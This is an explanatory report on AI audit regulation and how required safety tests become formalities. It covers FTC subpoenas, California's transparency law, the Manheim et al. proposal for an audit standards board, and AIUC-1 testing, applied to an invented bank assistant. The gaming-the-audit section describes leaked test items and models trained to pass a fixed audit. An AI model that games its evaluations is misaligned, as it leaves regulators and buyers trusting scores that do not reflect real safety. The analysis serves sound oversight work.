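In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). These are demands for evidence, not findings that either company broke the law, but they show why a company should expect outsiders to compare its public statements with its internal test results.

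Some states have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but lets them choose their own tests. They must also publish summaries of the results and of any outside evaluators' role, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks.

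The ten state bills that Disclose.io reviewed were proposals, so an auditor should check whether a bill has become law before using it as a criterion. The invented bank is British, so most of these rules don't apply to it. Even a US bank with the same assistant would answer mainly to banking regulators, because the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices does not extend to banks.

### When a required test becomes a formality

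If a law requires tests, companies may get better at passing them without making their systems safer. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that badly designed audits can do active harm. They point out that ChatGPT's underlying model and modes of interaction changed in less than a year, so a fixed standard can soon be out of date. If doing better than a numerical limit costs money, companies have a reason to do no more than meet it. Test questions can leak into training data, after which a high score means little. A team that repeatedly tests a model against the same simple audit may end up training it to pass.

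Manheim and colleagues also object to letting developers quietly fix each problem as the auditor finds it. No developer could then fail the audit, and the public would never learn that the system had been unsafe. Auditors should therefore report failures even when the company has repaired them. The same objection could apply to AIUC-1, since AIUC helps clients close gaps before testing. A buyer would want the final report to list what AIUC found during this process.

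Manheim and colleagues propose an independent AI audit standards board, modelled partly on the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which keeps US accounting rules up to date. The board would issue principles, revise its guidance as systems changed, and possibly accredit auditors. Companies, auditors, regulators and the public would take part. Manheim and colleagues accept that auditors may work inside companies, as METR's team does at Anthropic, but want those auditors' confidentiality agreements made public.

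Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed board would not by itself prevent regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the people who regulate it. They leave the board's funding and structure for others to settle. They also argue that audits should provide information without imposing requirements, yet they want standards groups to define tests that a model must pass before release. The board would have to choose between these two roles, because companies will probably be less open with an auditor whose findings can stop a launch.

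AIUC has its own answer to the worry about formality. In the podcast episode *AIUC-1*, its co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a guest from the audit firm Schellman discuss a scheme with thousands of simulated attacks, quarterly updates and insurance through Lloyd's of London. The insurance is supposed to give the tester a financial reason to find problems. Both have a commercial interest in the scheme. The incentive is plausible, but it applies only to losses the policy covers. If the policy excluded unsuitable investment advice, the insurer would lose nothing when the bank's assistant gave it. Quarterly updates keep the tests current, but they do not stop a client from preparing for the categories it knows AIUC will test.

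If a regulator required every bank to run 60 scenarios on its assistant, a later reviewer could check the results even if the banks had run the tests without enthusiasm. She could read the transcripts, grade them again and rerun the scenarios, which she could not do with a policy document. This would work only if the banks kept complete records of the tests.

The regulator could make the test harder to game by fixing the rule under test and letting an independent auditor write new scenarios each year. The results would then be harder to compare, since a bank with two failures might have had easier scenarios than a bank with five. The regulator could reduce this problem by also giving every bank a small common set of scenarios and reporting the two results separately.
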